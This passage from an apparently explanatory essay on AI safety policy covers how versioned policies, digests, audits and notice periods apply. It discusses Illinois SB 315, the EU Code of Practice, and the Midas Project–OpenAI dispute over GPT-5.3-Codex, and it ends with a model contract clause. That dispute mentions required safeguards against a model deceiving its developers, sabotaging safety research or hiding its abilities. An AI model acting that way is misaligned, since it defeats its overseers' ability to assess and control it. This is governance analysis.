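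Illinois will go further with SB 315. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. If a developer revises its framework as often as Anthropic did in 2026, several versions will have been in force during the audited year. An auditor who reports only that the company "complied with its framework in 2028" could mean that every release met the rules in force when it came out, or that every release met the rules as they stood in December. The audit report should list each version with its digest and dates, and test each release against the version in force at the time.

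The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, has more precise rules on versions. Companies that sign this voluntary code can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Whenever a signatory updates its safety framework, it must include a changelog that explains how and why the text changed, with a version number and a date. It must also give the EU's AI Office the unredacted text within five business days of confirming it. If the developer in the timeline had signed the Code, the AI Office would have had the new policy about a week after day 0, before the release. The public might not have seen it, because the Code requires signatories to publish only a summary, and only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

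The Code also includes a form on which providers document each model and give evidence of its authenticity, though only "where available". The suggested evidence is a secure hash for a model that the provider distributes, or a web address for one that it runs as a service. The hash identifies exact files, but the web address is a changeable name. A provider that runs its own model could still record a plain or sealed digest of the weights, but the form doesn't ask for one.

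### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

Companies and their critics can also disagree about a text that nobody has changed. On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programming. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) described it as the first model OpenAI was treating as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level, but could not rule it out.

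Within days, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the framework and therefore SB 53. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes both sides' readings of the framework. According to the Midas Project, a High rating in cybersecurity requires safeguards against a model that deceives its developers, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. OpenAI did not appear to have had those safeguards in place before the release.

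OpenAI replied that the framework requires them only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, a model's ability to work for long periods without human help. OpenAI's tests and internal experts had not found this ability in GPT-5.3-Codex. The company conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had used the system card to clarify what it meant.

Critics rejected this. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode wrote that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not be sure the model lacked autonomy, because a less advanced predecessor had already led the benchmarks for autonomous work. It added that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release.

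The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…* (2026) reports that experts again questioned OpenAI's compliance with the same safeguard in July. The February complaint had apparently received no public ruling by then.

A digest would have proved that both sides were reading the same framework, which neither disputed. They disagreed about how it applied to particular cases:

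| Cybersecurity | Long-range autonomy | Safeguards needed, on the Midas Project's reading | Safeguards needed, on OpenAI's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Present | Yes | Yes |
| High | Absent | Yes | No |
| High | Uncertain | Yes | Depends on who has to prove what |

GPT-5.3-Codex arguably belonged in the last row. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on indirect tests. It had added cybersecurity safeguards because it was uncertain about the risk, but it did not do the same for autonomy because the capability had not been demonstrated. A company may have good reasons to use different standards of proof for different risks, but its policy should state them.

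SB 53 may also treat an honest misreading harshly. The law has a good-faith exception for statements about compliance, but none for failing to comply. If a court adopted the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI's sincere belief in its own reading would not be a defense under that exception, although the size of the penalty would depend on the violation's severity.

### Making the meaning clear before a release

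If OpenAI had included a few worked cases like those in the table, readers could have raised the disagreement months before the release. Definitions help for the same reason. In March the auditor counted 388 refusals out of 400, above the 380 needed for the 95 percent pass mark. Suppose that in nine of those 388 answers the model declined the request but still gave away a useful detail. If these don't count as refusals, the total falls to 379, or 94.75 percent, and the model fails, even though all the digests in the manifest still match.

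No company can anticipate every case, so it will sometimes have to interpret its own policy, and the date of the interpretation matters. OpenAI published its clarification in the document released with the new model, so outsiders could not tell whether the company had always read the framework that way or had adopted that reading to suit the model. If OpenAI had logged the clarification a month earlier, critics could still have called it wrong, but they would have had less reason to think it was tailored to the model.

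Reinterpreting a policy can change what a company may do as much as amending it can. A company that promises notice before it amends its policy should give the same notice before it reinterprets the policy in its own favor.

### Notice and speed

A digest identifies a text but doesn't stop the developer from replacing it. The developer can log Policy 3 on Monday and a weaker version on Tuesday, and both entries will be accurate. Federal agencies can also change the standards in their regulations, but 1 CFR part 51 requires them to publish a notice, amend the regulation and file a copy of the new text.

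The case for notice is strongest when a company wants to weaken a policy. Customers may have chosen the product because of the old text, and regulators may have relied on it when they decided against stricter rules. Notice lets them make other arrangements, or object while they can still affect the decision. It also makes it harder for a company to lower a standard that its newest model has just failed.

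However, a company may need to correct a mistake quickly. Suppose a policy requires a filter that turns out to block poison-control doctors from getting urgent information. If the company had to give a month's notice before changing the policy, the doctors would go without that information for a month. Companies may also respond to strict notice rules by making vaguer, less demanding promises that they rarely need to amend. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, described SB 53 as requiring little more than a voluntary plan that a company communicates honestly and changes as needed.

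Advance notice therefore makes sense for changes that weaken a policy, with a narrow exception for emergencies, while stricter rules should be able to take effect immediately. One test for weakening is whether the new text would allow any release that the current text forbids. A large rewrite, such as version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, may be stricter in some places and weaker in others. Such a rewrite would need notice, but the company could publish the stricter parts separately and apply them immediately.

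### A model clause

The clause below combines these ideas for Policy 3, again with shortened digests.

```
1. TEXT       "Policy 3" means version 1 of the document with that
              title, SHA-256 digest a09d52..., log entry 3.

2. LOCATION   The developer publishes the text at [address]. The
              auditor keeps a copy. A copy counts only if it matches
              the digest.

3. START      Version 1 takes effect on March 6.

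4. SOURCES    "Suite 2" means the requests with digest d7730b...,
              log entry 2.

5. CHANGES    The developer must log and publish each new version with
              its number, its digest, a marked copy and the reasons.
              The new version then takes effect
              (a) after 30 days, if it would allow any release that
                  the current version forbids;
              (b) at once, in all other cases.
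              In an emergency, the developer may suspend a rule for up
              to 14 days for systems already in use. It must publish
              the reason the same day.

6. RELEASES   A release is the first public use of a system in which
              any component listed as exact has changed. The version
              in effect on that day governs the release.

7. SYSTEMS    A stricter version applies to systems already in use
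   IN USE     after 90 days. No later version excuses an earlier
              breach.

8. MEANING    The developer may rely on its own interpretation only
              for releases at least 30 days after logging it.

9. RECORDS    The developer keeps every version online while any
              system released under it is in use, and for five years
              afterwards.
```

The reference can still change to a new text, because the developer can replace version 1 without the hospital's consent. But the text of each version is fixed, and clauses 5 to 7 determine which version applies on a given day.

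In the timeline with the 93 percent model, the old pass mark now applies to the release on day 10, so the model fails. If the developer logs and publishes the lower mark on day 0, it can release the model on day 30. If it waits until day 30 to publish the mark, it can't release the model until day 60. Critics have a month to object to the lower mark, but they can't veto it.

The clause also preserves the March audit. The auditor reported that Assistant 4 passed Suite 2 as Policy 3 requires, and clauses 1 and 4 tie the names "Suite 2" and "Policy 3" to the March texts. When the developer raises the pass mark to 98 percent on May 27, the stricter mark applies at once to new releases, but the March result of 97 percent remains a pass under version 1. If the March model were still in use, it would have until August 25 to meet the new mark.

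However, the developer replaced that model with a retrained one on April 14. The auditor's manifest lists the weights as an exact component, so clause 6 treats the retrained model as a new release, which had to pass the test first. Nobody had tested it, so the developer has been in breach since April, which the unchanged name "Assistant 4" concealed.

The new line in Prompt 7 on May 6 counts as another release, because the prompt template is an exact component too. This rule may be too strict for a developer that edits its prompt every week. The auditor could instead let the prompt vary within limits and require a shorter test for each edit, but would have to decide this before the audit.

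In June, the second auditor measures a 91 percent refusal rate on the institute's new set of 420 requests. This is not a failure under clause 4, because the policy refers to the original 400 requests, but it is a warning, and the auditor should run the original requests on the retrained model. If the model refuses 364 of them, also 91 percent, it fails both versions of the policy.

The developer and the hospital could still disagree about whether a change weakens the policy. The contract can let the auditor decide and apply the 30-day period until the auditor does, because a short delay usually does less harm than a release under a weaker rule that nobody has had time to examine.
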